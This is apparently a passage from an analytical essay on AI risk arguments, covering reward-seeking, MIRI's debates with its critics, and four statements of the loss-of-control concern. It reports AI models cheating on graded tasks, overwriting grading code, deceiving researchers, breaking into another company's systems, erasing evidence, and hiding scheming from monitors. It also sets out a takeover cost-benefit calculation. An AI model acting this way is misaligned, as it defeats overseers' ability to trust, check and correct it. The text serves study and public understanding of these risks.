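A rough calculation with the Beam formula shows how this could happen. Suppose that in 0.1 percent of its attempts at any task, a model reasons about what the grader will reward. Each task also has its own shortcut, which the model uses in 20 percent of attempts at that task and never on other tasks. Reasoning about the grader and using a shortcut raise the score by the same amount. With ten equally common tasks, each shortcut appears in 2 percent of all attempts, so at first it gains strength 20 times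 as fast as reasoning about the grader. With 1,000 tasks, each shortcut appears in only 0.02 percent, and reasoning about the grader gains strength five times as fast as any shortcut.

In this example, the crossover point is 200 tasks. It would be 2,000 if thinking about the grader were initially ten times rarer. Similarly, in the toy model in *Physics of RL*, enough variety in training can make reward-seeking dominant even if it starts out very rare.

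The weakness of this argument is that trying to do what the developers want also works on all 1,000 tasks, and it may be far more common than reward-seeking at the start. Varied training should strengthen both strategies, and reward-seeking has an advantage only on tasks where the grader rewards something the developers don't want. So the argument gives developers a good reason to fix their graders, but it doesn't show that varied training must produce reward-seekers.

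A reward-seeker is also less frightening than a paperclip maximizer. According to Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs*, it seeks only the reward for what it is doing now, so separate copies generally don't share a goal they could conspire to achieve. Many such systems would also take little to satisfy. Redwood still expects vastly superhuman reward-seekers to pose an enormous risk of people losing control. Bostrom's AI that seizes its own reward signal would be an extreme case.

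### Prompts that push and models that notice

Experimenters often have to pressure a model before it misbehaves, and the pressure may explain the misbehavior. *Beyond the greenwash* (2026) examines whether language models continue to protect living things under pressure, such as a quota, a threat to decommission the model, or an order to treat one metric as the sole objective. That order recreates the literal-instruction version of the paperclip maximizer in a laboratory. If a model had sacrificed a forest after receiving it, that would have been useful evidence that the model obeys bad orders, but not that it had a goal of its own.

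The model that copied itself to make money may also have been playing the part that the scenario seemed to call for. Researchers could test this by giving a model the same task in two settings, one where copying itself would help and one where it would be useless. A model that copied itself only when it helped would be reasoning about means and ends, while one that copied itself in both settings would probably be reproducing a familiar story.

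More capable models may behave well when they suspect a test. Apollo Research's summary of its work, *A Science of Scheming*, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra falsified data labels in 0.17 percent of test runs, compared with 36 percent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. However, Astra's output mentioned that it might be in a test in 41 to 51 percent of samples. Apollo, which had only three days to test the model, concluded that the low rates were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment either way. OpenAI also acknowledges that models' awareness of being tested has already influenced the results of alignment evaluations.

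When Højmark and colleagues stated the grader's preference directly, some models treated it as a trap. One decided to side with users because it thought the graders would reward that, so it passed a test meant to detect reward-seeking even though it was seeking reward. The researchers used invented documents partly to avoid this problem.

Their method also has a limitation that better disguise wouldn't remove. It can't distinguish a model that wants the grader's approval for its own sake from one that wants approval only so that nobody will alter some other goal. Only the second resembles Bostrom's AI, which cooperates until people can no longer stop it. Bronson Schoen, a co-author of the study, thinks current models are mostly after reward and are not plotting toward a lasting goal. But in an interview for The Cognitive Revolution's *RL's a Hell of a Drug*, he warned that a model with a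 real long-term goal could behave exactly like one that was only gaming a test, and that this will matter more as companies train models on longer tasks.

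## What deployed language models show about the older arguments

Experimenters usually arrange the conditions in which a model misbehaves, but some publicly released models cheat without anyone encouraging them. METR, a research organization that tests how well AI systems carry out long tasks on their own, collected some of the clearest examples in 2025, when it gave programming tasks to OpenAI's o3 and other models.

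### Did o3 know it was cheating?

In one example from METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), o3 had to write a fast program for a graphics chip. METR's scoring software computed the correct answer in advance, then timed o3's program and compared its output with that answer. o3's program found the stored answer and returned it, and also interfered with the timing so that it seemed to finish almost instantly. On another task, o3 replaced the grading code with code that always gave full marks.

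METR asked o3 ten times whether its plan for the graphics chip matched the user's intention, and o3 answered no every time. On a third task, METR added various instructions to the prompt and ran o3 20 times with each. Telling o3 not to cheat, or to solve the problem in the intended way, made almost no difference, and it still planned to cheat in most runs. When the prompt presented the work as helping scientists with research that had real-world consequences, o3 planned to cheat in 14 of the 20 runs.

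o3 kept cheating after METR told it to stop, which is nearly the reverse of the literal-instruction version, where the machine follows orders to the letter. METR contrasts o3 with the boat-racing agent, which had no general idea of what a race was and so couldn't have known that it was cheating. A capable system can evidently recognize that people don't want something and do it anyway, which is what Bensinger meant when he said that the genie knows but doesn't care.

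It is less clear what o3 recognized while it was cheating, because METR asked the question afterward. OpenAI let METR read a small sample of o3's private reasoning, and the passages METR's software had flagged discussed ways to cheat. So the cheating wasn't accidental, but a model can plan a shortcut without considering what the user would think of it. On some tasks, o3 consistently said it had done what the user wanted. METR also suggests that models may see such tasks as a game in which unconventional solutions are part of the challenge, and it expects that o3 could tell the story about the scientists was contrived.

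METR attributes o3's cheating to reinforcement learning, in which cheating sometimes earned a high score. It inferred this from o3's behavior and did not observe the training. o3 received no reward for its results in METR's tests, so it was presumably repeating a habit from training. The case would then combine the flawed-measure and learned-goal versions, since the habit continued without the score that produced it.

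METR caught o3 cheating in 0.7 percent of runs on one large collection of tasks. Cheating was more than 43 times as common in a second collection, perhaps because o3 could read the scoring code there or because the tasks were harder. On one task in the second collection, o3 cheated every time. METR thinks it may have missed many cases. Because the rate varies this much between two sets of programming tasks, it is a poor guide to how often o3 cheats in ordinary use.

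### Incidents from 2026

Newer models have caused similar trouble. In September 2026, OpenAI canceled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) relays a Wall Street Journal report that the model had tried to deceive OpenAI's researchers and had gone beyond its assigned tasks. *More Deceptive Than Predecessor* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that OpenAI's safety head, Saachi Jain, said the model did worse than the previous one on tests of whether it stayed within what it was authorized to do and how it reported its own actions.

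Jain's comparison doesn't show what in the training made the newer model worse. The model may have exceeded its authority because training rewarded finished tasks regardless of how it finished them, or because it misjudged what it was allowed to do. It might also have had some aim of its own, but these reports can be explained without assuming so.

In July, OpenAI models undergoing cybersecurity tests broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI called this an unintended by-product of the models' attempts to solve the tests, and described reward hacking as a common problem in training and evaluation. By that account, the models gained unauthorized access because it helped with a task. This is a real but limited example of the behavior that instrumental convergence predicts. It isn't evidence that the models were pursuing lasting power, and OpenAI had switched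 off some of their usual safeguards to measure what they could do.

METR studied the agents that AI companies use internally, and its *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that these agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a "minimal 'rogue deployment,'" in which agents run without human knowledge. Futurism's *Rogue's Gallery* describes two of the cases, in which an Anthropic agent used a loophole although the programmer had told it not to cheat, and an OpenAI agent ignored an instruction to use certain software and then added code to erase the evidence. METR's researchers weren't alarmed yet, partly because they doubted that any of the models could hide such activity on a large scale.

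Like the catalog of specification gaming, these reports don't measure how often models misbehave, because uneventful conversations go unreported and some misbehavior may have gone unnoticed. The incidents show that certain failures happen in capable models, sometimes against explicit instructions.

### What MIRI once said was hard

Matthew Barnett, who later co-founded the AI company Mechanize, thinks the models' understanding of what people want should have changed more minds. He argued in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023) that GPT-4 made part of the alignment problem look easier than Yudkowsky and others at MIRI used to say it was.

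Barnett was writing about what MIRI called value identification, which means building something that can report how good any outcome is. Designers could then use those reports as an AI's objective. He didn't accuse MIRI of thinking that a superintelligence would fail to understand people. An AI that merely understood human values wouldn't solve the problem, since it could lie about them or keep quiet. But GPT-4 gives sensible answers to moral questions, and Barnett thought it was approaching the judgment of an average person. He accepted that this doesn't make any AI care about the answers.

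Older texts support him on the history. In "The Hidden Complexity of Wishes," Yudkowsky imagined someone wishing for their mother to be farther from the center of a burning building. The device granting the wish throws her out. "You failed to ask for what you really wanted," he wrote. In 2016 Nate Soares wrote that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human "would be no easy task." In a 2017 talk, he described the scene in *Fantasia* where Mickey Mouse orders a magic broom to fill a cauldron and it floods the room. "As fictional depictions of AI go, this is pretty realistic," he said. He also said the "critical work is mostly in designing an effective value learning process" and making sure the AI then optimizes what it has learned.

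Other passages from the same period support MIRI. In its 2017 research agenda, MIRI warned that an AI clever enough to work out the intended goals wasn't enough, because "the system must also somehow be deliberately constructed to pursue them." It compared such an AI to people who learn that sex evolved for reproduction and keep using contraceptives. Soares also warned in the abstract of his 2016 paper that a machine could understand its designers' intentions without acting on them.

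Yudkowsky replied that he had "never since 1996" thought a superintelligence would have trouble predicting what people approve of. Getting something into an AI's preferences, he wrote, "is different from getting it into the AI's predictive model," and MIRI had always been talking about preferences. This is a good answer to the claim that MIRI expected stupid machines, but Barnett had explicitly denied making that claim. The texts show that MIRI thought it was hard both to describe what people value and to make a system pursue it. Progress on describing values can be good news even if making a system pursue them was always harder.

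Timing helps to explain why the two sides misunderstood each other. A reader who later reviewed Barnett's post recalled that people in the field had known in 2007 that a superintelligence could work out human values, but had expected this to come too late, because the superintelligence would kill everyone. By 2023, models that nobody considered superintelligent could work out human values fairly well. Barnett also quotes a colleague of Yudkowsky's conceding that neither of them had expected AI to handle language so well so early.

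Designers could write a short program that asks a language model whether an outcome is good, and use the answers as another AI's objective. One of MIRI's defenders objected that a program could just as easily phone a stranger, and nobody thinks that would solve alignment. Others answered that a stranger would be slow and have little idea what the AI was planning, whereas a language model could check every step. That is a real advantage, but METR warns that punishing a model whenever a second model catches it cheating also rewards cheating that the second model can't detect, and cites evidence that this happens. A language model that judges ordinary cases reliably may therefore still be a poor objective for an AI that is searching for ways to satisfy it.

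The rest of the argument was about whether training can make a system care about people. Bensinger repeated the point that learning about the world helps with almost any goal, while caring about people doesn't. He said reality "bites back" when an AI has false beliefs, but not when it has the wrong preferences. A commenter objected that training can bite back too, since developers can reward good conduct in as many examples as they like. Bensinger replied with the example of an AI that developers train to fill the universe with diamonds. The AI might want to calculate digits of pi, but believe that making diamonds was the best way to get the chance. It would behave perfectly in training, so no reward could distinguish it from an AI that wanted diamonds for their own sake.

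Bensinger's example shows that rewarding behavior can't rule out a bad goal, but it doesn't show that training would often produce this strange combination of goal and belief. The commenter expected further training to correct increasingly subtle mistakes, as it does with other skills.

Bensinger also conceded that, in the field's own explanations, "we should have been more explicit about the importance of inner alignment." If readers concluded from stories about wishes and brooms that the whole danger lay in badly chosen objectives, they had missed something that MIRI believed but hadn't stressed enough.

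More than a year after his original post, Barnett restated his case with the instruction "make as many paperclips as you can." He said people commonly believed around 2015 that an AI would follow such an instruction, or a goal written in code, rigidly to its extreme. Current language models usually do what the user meant. He is right that this counts against the literal-instruction version as a description of these models, although o3's behavior shows that there are exceptions.

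### Imitators instead of maximizers

In *Today's AIs Aren't Paperclip Maximizers. That Doesn't Mean They're Not Risky* (May 2025), the law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein attribute this good behavior to how developers make language models. They argue that the classic case for catastrophe treats an AI's goal as a random draw from all possible goals, but a system that learns by imitating human text is likely to acquire roughly human goals along with its human way of reasoning. They find it hard to imagine a chatbot fetching some paperclips for a user and then using up the world's resources to recount them.

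They also question the idea that an AI would race to improve itself. A rational AI couldn't be sure that a more powerful successor would share its goals, so it would face the same alignment problem that people face now. This objection to one form of instrumental convergence is weaker if the AI can improve itself in small steps and check its goals after each one.

Salib and Goldstein go too far when they say that the behavior of language models "seems to refute" worries about instrumental convergence. The thesis is about what systems would do if they pursued goals single-mindedly, so models that behave differently can't refute it. Their evidence works better against the assumption that capable AI must be a maximizer, because it shows that a model can be very good at reasoning without tending to take anything to extremes.

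However, Salib and Goldstein don't expect this to last automatically. Reasoning models such as o3 begin with imitation, then go through reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a computer can check. This second stage resembles the training of AlphaZero, a program that mastered board games and often chose strategies that people found alien. The two warn that this stage could pull models away from human goals. METR's findings about o3, published the following month, look much like an early instance of this.

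Salib and Goldstein also worry about a catastrophe that doesn't require AI systems to have strange goals such as maximizing paperclips. People fight wars over scarce resources, so even fairly humanlike AI systems could come into similar conflict with humanity. Each side's behavior would depend on what it expected from the other. Salib and Goldstein therefore propose giving sufficiently capable AI systems some basic legal rights, including the right to own property, make contracts and bring certain lawsuits, so that both sides have more to gain from cooperation. A critic might reasonably ask whether property rights would make it easier for AI systems to accumulate power.

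### Byrnes on where ruthlessness comes from

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, agrees that imitation makes today's models mild. But in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026), he predicts that artificial superintelligence (ASI) will by default lie, cheat and steal whenever that serves its goals, without caring whether anyone lives or dies. He says most people worried about AI don't expect this as the default, including those he associates with Anthropic and the effective altruism movement, and he places himself in a smaller, more pessimistic group.

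Byrnes begins by asking how an AI that could found companies or invent new sciences would find actions that work, since it couldn't do these things by acting at random. He thinks only two explanations are plausible: the AI imitates skilled people, or it is a consequentialist agent.

Language models pick up some human decency through imitation, because the people in the training data mostly aren't ruthless. A consequentialist search, by contrast, looks for anything that works. Byrnes says it turns "it's good if the human is happy" into maximizing the probability that the human is happy, perhaps with drugs, and "it's bad to lie" into "it's bad to get caught lying."

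Byrnes then considers two cases. If language models continue to get nearly all their abilities from imitation, he thinks they will never go far enough beyond human knowledge to become superintelligent, and someone will eventually build another kind of AI that can. If developers do get language models that far, he thinks they will do it by adding consequentialist learning. In both cases, he expects the resulting AI to be ruthless unless someone works out how to prevent it. Readers who think language models already go well beyond what people have taught them can reject his account of the first case, but they still have to respond to the second.

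Byrnes imagines sealing millions of language models in a virtual world for the equivalent of thousands of years. Humans in a similar position invented language, science and industry without outside help. To do the same, the models would have to keep learning, and they would need a way to select which new ideas to keep. If they kept whatever seemed right to them, he expects small errors would build up until the process produced nonsense. If they instead kept what succeeded by some objective standard, that standard would gradually replace the influence of the human text they started from.

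One commenter gave better than even odds that developers could prevent this by continuing to train the model's character as it learned, so that the standard of success would never be the only influence on it. People also interpret new experiences using the values they already have, which often strengthens those values. Byrnes replied that he didn't see how such learning would work in detail, and that people who expect it to turn out well tend not to explain how. That is a fair challenge, but it doesn't show that the success standard must eventually crowd out everything else, because developers choose the mix of influences, at least while they control the training.

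Another commenter pointed out that humans plan toward goals well enough to build a civilization, yet most aren't ruthless. Byrnes agrees. He thinks evolution gave people social instincts that make them care about one another, and that engineers could probably build something similar into an AI if they understood how those instincts work. He is therefore claiming that nobody yet knows how to build a capable consequentialist AI that is also kind. This is much weaker than saying that intelligence and ruthlessness go together, and it means the outcome depends on how quickly researchers learn.

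The commenter doubted that engineers would need to copy any particular human instinct. People constantly check whether their friends and partners are trustworthy, the commenter argued, and evolution made many people sincerely trustworthy because keeping up a pretense is hard. Developers can check an AI far more thoroughly, for instance by running it repeatedly in invented situations or examining its internals. Byrnes answered that a superintelligence would find pretending easy and would often recognize a test. He added that training against signs of scheming might only teach the AI to hide its thoughts. METR has the same concern about training against cheating.

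A more technical objection is that a planning AI directly maximizes its own internal estimate of how good a plan is, rather than anything in the world. That estimate could depend on concepts such as promise-keeping or obedience, so the AI could search hard for the best plan and still reject every plan that involved breaking a promise. The commenter who raised this objection also noticed a weakness in it, which is that a hard enough search might find a plan that the estimate wrongly scores as promise-keeping. This is the flawed-measure problem again, with the AI's internal estimate as the flawed measure.

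Experiments and incidents so far fit part of Byrnes's account. The late version of o3 was honest or dishonest depending on what it predicted the grader would reward, which is close to what Byrnes says happens to a rule against lying. But he also thinks language models owe almost all their abilities to imitation. That view is compatible with o3's behavior if reinforcement learning mainly changes how a model uses abilities it already has. In that case, even a modest amount of reinforcement learning can affect a model's character, and developers may face this problem well before superintelligence.

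### Could anything prove the pessimists wrong?

Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in 2025. They argue that present training methods will give a superintelligence preferences nobody can predict, and that it will kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing them. Two months later, *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) complained that the book relies on parables and an analogy with evolution where it needs evidence. It also accused Yudkowsky and Soares of failing to anticipate language models and then insisting that their theory had always been compatible with these models.

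Yudkowsky already feared disaster before today's language models existed, when he expected programmers to design an AI's goals deliberately. He now fears it partly because they don't design them that way. A defender can answer that these are separate difficulties and that the newer one adds to the older. In the 2023 discussion, Yudkowsky said that deep learning was a "huge update against alignment success" because it is so opaque, while language models were a small update in favor. So he revises his view in response to events, even if his main conclusion hasn't changed.

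In the book's online appendix, Yudkowsky and Soares cite evidence that includes models that blackmailed people in tests, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's regular cheating on coding tasks, and chatbots that drove users to delusion. Barnett and colleagues reply that this behavior is rare, and distinctly human rather than alien. People do cheat, but perhaps not in the same circumstances as the models. METR offered people money for high scores on its tasks and knew of only one who had cheated the way the models did, though it adds that people had easier ways to cheat, such as starting the clock late.

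Barnett and colleagues point to the millions of people who use AI every day without catching it plotting to kill everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares consider this weak evidence because companies trained the models repeatedly until they sounded friendly. Barnett and colleagues compare this reasoning to suspecting that a coworker who brings cookies to the office is trying to poison everyone. They argue that this is possible, but that nobody should believe it without specific evidence.

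How much friendly chatbots should count as evidence depends on how strongly each theory predicted them. Suppose someone considers the optimistic and pessimistic theories equally likely, and the optimistic one makes friendly chatbots certain. If the pessimistic theory gave them an 80 percent chance, seeing them lowers its probability from 50 percent to about 44 percent. If it gave them only a 10 percent chance, its probability drops to about 9 percent. Yudkowsky and Soares reason as if the first figure is right, and their critics as if the second is. The critics can fairly complain that Yudkowsky and Soares didn't state such a figure before the chatbots existed.

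Byrnes does better on this point. When a commenter asked what would change his mind, he said he would "definitely" feel confused if a company trained a language model by reinforcement alone, with no imitation, and it was not ruthless. He would probably feel confused if a model had so much reinforcement learning that its reasoning no longer resembled any language, yet it still behaved well. He warned that confusion was weaker than changing his mind, but researchers could at least look for these results before anyone builds a superintelligence.

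The book's website also has a page, *If AIs are trained on human data*, on the argument that human training data should produce human values. The page allows that some drives loosely related to human concepts might survive in a superintelligence, but says that "caring in exactly the right way is a narrow target." This repeats the fragility of value argument, and someone still has to show how narrow the target is for a system that starts from human writing.

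The two sides also disagree about whether people will be able to correct their mistakes. According to Yudkowsky and Soares, engineers can test their ideas only while an AI is too weak to kill everyone, and those ideas must then work the first time on an AI that is strong enough to do so. Barnett and colleagues see no sharp line between the two. They point to Microsoft, which would be hard to shut down but can't take over the world, and expect AI systems to spend a long time in a similar position while developers find and fix problems. They also note that OpenAI's models became far more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5.

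GPT-6.1 Astra gives some support to both sides. OpenAI found its faults before release and held it back, which is how Barnett and colleagues expect the process to work, but the new model had done worse than its predecessor in those areas. The Hugging Face intrusion was less reassuring. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI didn't learn of it until a week later, then paused training for two weeks to strengthen its safeguards. This response came soon enough because the models couldn't stop anyone from correcting them.

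## What a fair statement of the concern contains

People who worry about AI have written several statements of the concern for outsiders, and most do not need the paperclip example. No single statement represents the whole field, but comparing four of them shows where its members agree and disagree.

### Four statements

MIRI's *The Problem* is the bleakest of the statements discussed here. It appeared on MIRI's website in February 2025, and MIRI describes it as independent of the book by Yudkowsky and Soares. MIRI expects AI to pass the best human scientists quickly, because computers are faster than brains and much easier to redesign and enlarge. *The Problem* asks readers to picture, as a minimum, a small nation of brilliant scientists working around the clock at ten thousand times normal speed. They would do about two hundred years of thinking in a week, though experiments would slow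 them down.

MIRI also thinks that doing long, difficult tasks is essentially the same as pursuing a goal. Its example is the chess program Stockfish, which constantly changes its plans but always plays to win. An AI that pursued the wrong goal in this way would treat anyone who tried to correct it as an obstacle.

MIRI considers inner alignment the more basic problem. It says developers aren't on track for a "be careful what you wish for" catastrophe, because they are nowhere near able to "make wishes" with a superintelligence. Critics who say the field still relies on genie stories therefore can't fairly cite this document as an example.

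MIRI does overstate its case in parts of *The Problem*. It writes that once AI can do something at all, it vastly outstrips people almost immediately. A commenter in the online discussion objected that this hadn't been true of chess, essay writing or computer code. Someone who replied in defense of the document's basic point agreed that the passage was "decidedly hyperbolic."

Carlsmith's 2021 report on power-seeking AI sets out a case that readers can check step by step. He then worked at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organization. In his 2025 post *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, he recalls that his team wanted a thoughtful person who didn't trust them to be able to follow their reasoning and point out mistakes. He argues that by 2070:

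1. People will be able to build, at a reasonable cost, AI systems that make plans, understand what power would do for them, and outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science or strategy.
2. People will have strong incentives to build and use such systems.
3. Systems that never seek power in unintended ways will be much harder to build than systems that would do so but still look attractive to use.
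4. Some systems in use will seek power in ways that cause, say, more than a trillion dollars of damage in total.
5. This will continue until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power.
6. That loss will be an existential catastrophe, meaning that it destroys humanity's long-term potential.

Carlsmith estimates each premise's probability on the assumption that the earlier ones are true, then multiplies the six figures. He arrived at about 5 percent in 2021 and raised this to more than 10 percent in May 2022. Because he multiplies the figures, people who accept every premise can still disagree widely about the result. Someone who gave each premise 60 percent would get about 5 percent, while someone who gave each 90 percent would get 53 percent. Reaching 90 percent overall would require more than 98 percent confidence in each premise. The total also depends on how the author divides the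 argument, and Carlsmith warns that multi-step estimates can mislead.

In a February 2025 essay, Carlsmith says that he and others had been too vague about instrumental convergence. An AI may have some reason to seek power and still have better reasons not to. He now asks how good the AI's ordinary options are, how likely a takeover is to succeed, how bad failure would be, and how much the AI objects to what a takeover would require it to do.

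Suppose an AI values continuing its job at 50, a successful takeover at 60 and a failed one at 0. If the probability of success is *p*, an attempt is worth 60*p*, which exceeds 50 only when *p* is above about 83 percent. If the AI also dislikes lying and violence enough to subtract 15, the attempt is never worthwhile, because even certain success is worth only 45. But an AI that could take over easily, in many different ways, might find a route it had no objection to, and then the small advantage of 60 over 50 would be enough. Carlsmith thinks older writing on AI risk mostly imagined an AI in that position, and he considers such an AI plausible but far from certain to exist.

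Amodei disputes the assumption of a single goal, but he also offers what he calls a "more moderate and more robust version" of pessimism. He imagines a data center holding the equivalent of 50 million people, all more capable than any Nobel Prize winner and working much faster than humans. Models already develop strange behaviors for many reasons, and he expects some of these to be focused and persistent, and some to be destructive. An AI might learn to rebel from science fiction, decide that people deserve extinction for eating animals, or conclude that it is playing a video game in which it must defeat everyone else.

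Amodei thinks nobody needs to know in advance which of these will happen. His version is easier to accept than MIRI's because it depends on less theory, but it is also harder to test because almost any odd behavior could count in its favor.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines loss of control as AI operating outside anyone's control when regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible. It lists three conditions for this: the AI has the necessary abilities, it tends to use them harmfully, and people deploy it where it has the opportunity. Opportunity depends partly on what the AI can reach and what it may do without asking. The customer-service system that handed out dangerous kettles could hurt many people, but a chatbot like that has far fewer chances to copy itself than a system with access to cloud computers.

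| Statement | Capability | Pursuit of goals | How goals go wrong | How AI gains power | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | Far beyond people in every area | Relentless, like a chess program | Training produces goals nobody can predict, and people can't specify good ones either | It hides its intentions, then wins with better technology | Extinction: over 90% without an aggressive policy response soon |
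| Carlsmith | Better than the best people at some tasks that bring power | Plans toward objectives | Developers can't fully control a system's objectives | One or many systems seek it, if that is their best option | Existential catastrophe by 2070: about 5%, later over 10% |
| Amodei | Beyond Nobel Prize winners in most fields, in millions of copies | Sometimes focused and persistent, with many motives | Stories, strange moral reasoning, unstable personalities and other causes | Military force or influence, with help from existing machines | No figure |
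| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | Able to evade oversight and block countermeasures | Able to carry out long-term plans | Badly specified goals, goals learned wrongly, or someone's deliberate direction | Through access and permissions that people give it, or that it obtains | No figure, because experts disagree |

### Where they conflict

All four describe AI that is highly capable, persistent, and hard for people to correct once something has gone wrong, and none of them depends on someone giving the AI a trivial order.

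MIRI and Amodei disagree most sharply about what we can learn from today's models. MIRI says you can't find out whether someone would abuse real power by giving them power in a board game while they know you are watching. Similarly, it thinks no test of a weak AI can show what a superintelligence would do with a real chance to take over. Amodei replies that people who don't build AI every day greatly underestimate how often tidy theories about it turn out wrong. MIRI is right that no test can safely include a real chance of taking over the world, but tests of weaker models can still show what training tends to produce. For example, o3's honesty came to depend more on its predictions of what would earn a reward.

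Carlsmith's position has also become more complicated. Anthropic, where he started work in November 2025, gives its models a written description of how they should behave. In his post about the move, Carlsmith takes seriously the argument that most of the danger comes from AI systems that disobey such documents, since it is easy to write "do not take over the world" and hard to get an AI to obey it. But he still sees some risk of catastrophe from an AI that does obey, as in the story of King Midas. He also says he worries substantially more about misalignment than is typical at Anthropic.

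The four statements mostly describe AI taking control from people, but other researchers define the danger more broadly. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that humans could lose control without any AI gaining it, if AI caused enough disruption. That outcome would resemble the paperclip story even less than MIRI's account does. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes cases where people deliberately release AI systems that act on their own.

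### How much power would an AI want?

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, presents one of the hardest objections to this concern. Showing that power would help agents with many different goals doesn't show that they would pursue it, let alone pursue it so far that they permanently disempowered humanity, as a catastrophe would require. Thorstad could use more money for nearly everything he wants, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law.

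Thorstad adds that "misaligned" can describe a very minor flaw, such as an AI valuing people drinking green tea slightly too much. To be dangerous in the way Carlsmith fears, an AI would have to care far too little about people losing power, or care about something else so much that it outweighed their loss. Thorstad thinks the known examples of learned goals are far less serious than this. In one, an agent that should have used keys to open chests collected keys and ignored the chests.

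Some of his evidence is weak. He asked GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumors in order to cure cancer faster, and it refused for sensible moral reasons. The refusal shows that the model knows what people would object to, but o3 cheated even though it knew, when METR asked, that users didn't want it to. His main point still holds, and Carlsmith concedes much of it in a later essay. The remaining dispute is largely about whether an AI will ever be able to take over so easily that a slight preference for doing so would be enough to make it try.

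### Six tests

These disagreements suggest what a writer should include in a fair account of the concern:

1. The writer names who holds the view. MIRI's 90 percent is not Amodei's opinion, nor that of a typical AI researcher.
2. The writer separates a bad instruction from a flawed measure and a learned goal. Better wording can fix only the first.
3. The writer explains why the AI would have power. A story that jumps from a factory to the whole planet leaves out the step that many critics doubt most.
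4. The writer marks what people have observed and what they are extrapolating, with dates. In February 2026 the *International AI Safety Report 2026* could say that agents reliably failed on longer tasks. By December they often finished software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more.
5. The writer gives the range of probabilities and says what each one measures. Carlsmith's figure covers only AI that seeks power, while many surveys ask about AI disasters of any kind.
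6. The writer includes the strongest objection. MIRI answers the suggestion that a superintelligence would keep people alive in order to trade with them, but Thorstad's objection is harder to answer.

These tests apply to attempts to explain the concern. Jokes and games don't need to pass them, nor does a classroom example that illustrates only the orthogonality thesis.

### Rewriting the paperclip sentence

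Attributing the sentence "An AI told to make paperclips will turn us into paperclips" to researchers at MIRI would not make it a fair statement of the concern. MIRI doesn't think anyone could reliably give a superintelligence a goal, even a silly one, so the attribution would be false.

A fair statement of the concern has to attribute the AI's harmful behavior to a flawed measure of success or a goal learned in training, rather than to an order to make paperclips. The paperclips can stay if the writer explains what they stand for, but the statement is clearer without them.

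"Will turn us into" hides two more problems. It doesn't explain how the AI got the power to do this, and it presents a disputed forecast as a certainty. Correcting both, and adding evidence, probabilities and an objection, produces something like this:

Some AI researchers worry that a future AI far more capable than people could permanently take control from them and perhaps kill them. They expect the cause to be a flaw in training rather than a foolish order. Developers might reward the AI for something slightly different from what they want, or it might learn a goal that matched their wishes only during training. If it also had access to money, computers and important infrastructure, it could gain more power and stop people from correcting it. Some models have already cheated on tasks against instructions, and in July 2026 OpenAI's models broke into another company's systems during a test.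 Nobody has seen an AI try to take over the world, so the predicted takeover is an extrapolation. MIRI's leaders put the chance of extinction above 90 percent unless governments act aggressively. In a 2023 survey, the median AI researcher gave 5 percent for extinction or something similarly bad from AI of any kind, and in an earlier study a group of successful forecasters gave 0.38 percent for extinction by 2100. Critics such as Thorstad reply that an AI could find power useful without wanting enough of it to cause a catastrophe.

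This is much longer than the original, and a reporter may have room for only one sentence. The reporter could write, "Some researchers fear that a very powerful AI could end up with a goal nobody intended and stop people from correcting it." That leaves out the evidence and the objection, but it is true and no harder to understand than the paperclip sentence.

### Rewriting a dismissal

Supporters of the concern often respond to the argument that AI doom is science fiction because a machine smart enough to take over the world would know we didn't want it to. Pinker has come close to saying this, but many critics rely on other arguments. Thorstad accepts that goals can go wrong, and Narayanan and Kapoor base their case on how organizations adopt technology.

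The critic's sentence also addresses only the version of the concern in which an AI takes instructions too literally, since an AI can know what people want without acting on it. Calling the concern science fiction hides the fact that the critic is also extrapolating, from models that people can still correct to much more capable ones.

A critic should also say how unlikely the danger is. Thorstad argues that the leading arguments for catastrophe fail, which is different from showing that a catastrophe won't happen. A fairer version might read:

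Some philosophers and computer scientists think nobody has shown that AI is likely to take control from people. They accept that an AI may have flawed goals and that power would help it achieve them. But more money would help most people, and they still wouldn't rob a bank to get it. An AI might likewise care about other things too much to sacrifice humanity. Organizations also tend to try a new technology on small jobs first, which gives them a chance to find its faults. Today's models usually do what people mean, although some cheat even when they can recognize that users would object. It is uncertain whether far more capable models will be as easy to correct. Critics disagree about how small the risk is, and many give no figure. Their argument is weakest for an AI that could take over with little effort, because it would need only a slight preference for doing so.

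A critic who is right about all of this has still answered only the worry that AI will act against people's wishes. Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, thinks many people mistakenly dismiss the whole danger because they find a rogue superintelligence implausible. He worries more about the power that superintelligence would give people, and about how much easier it would make it to create dangerous technologies. His concern would cover an AI that had no strange goals of its own but obediently helped someone design a plague.
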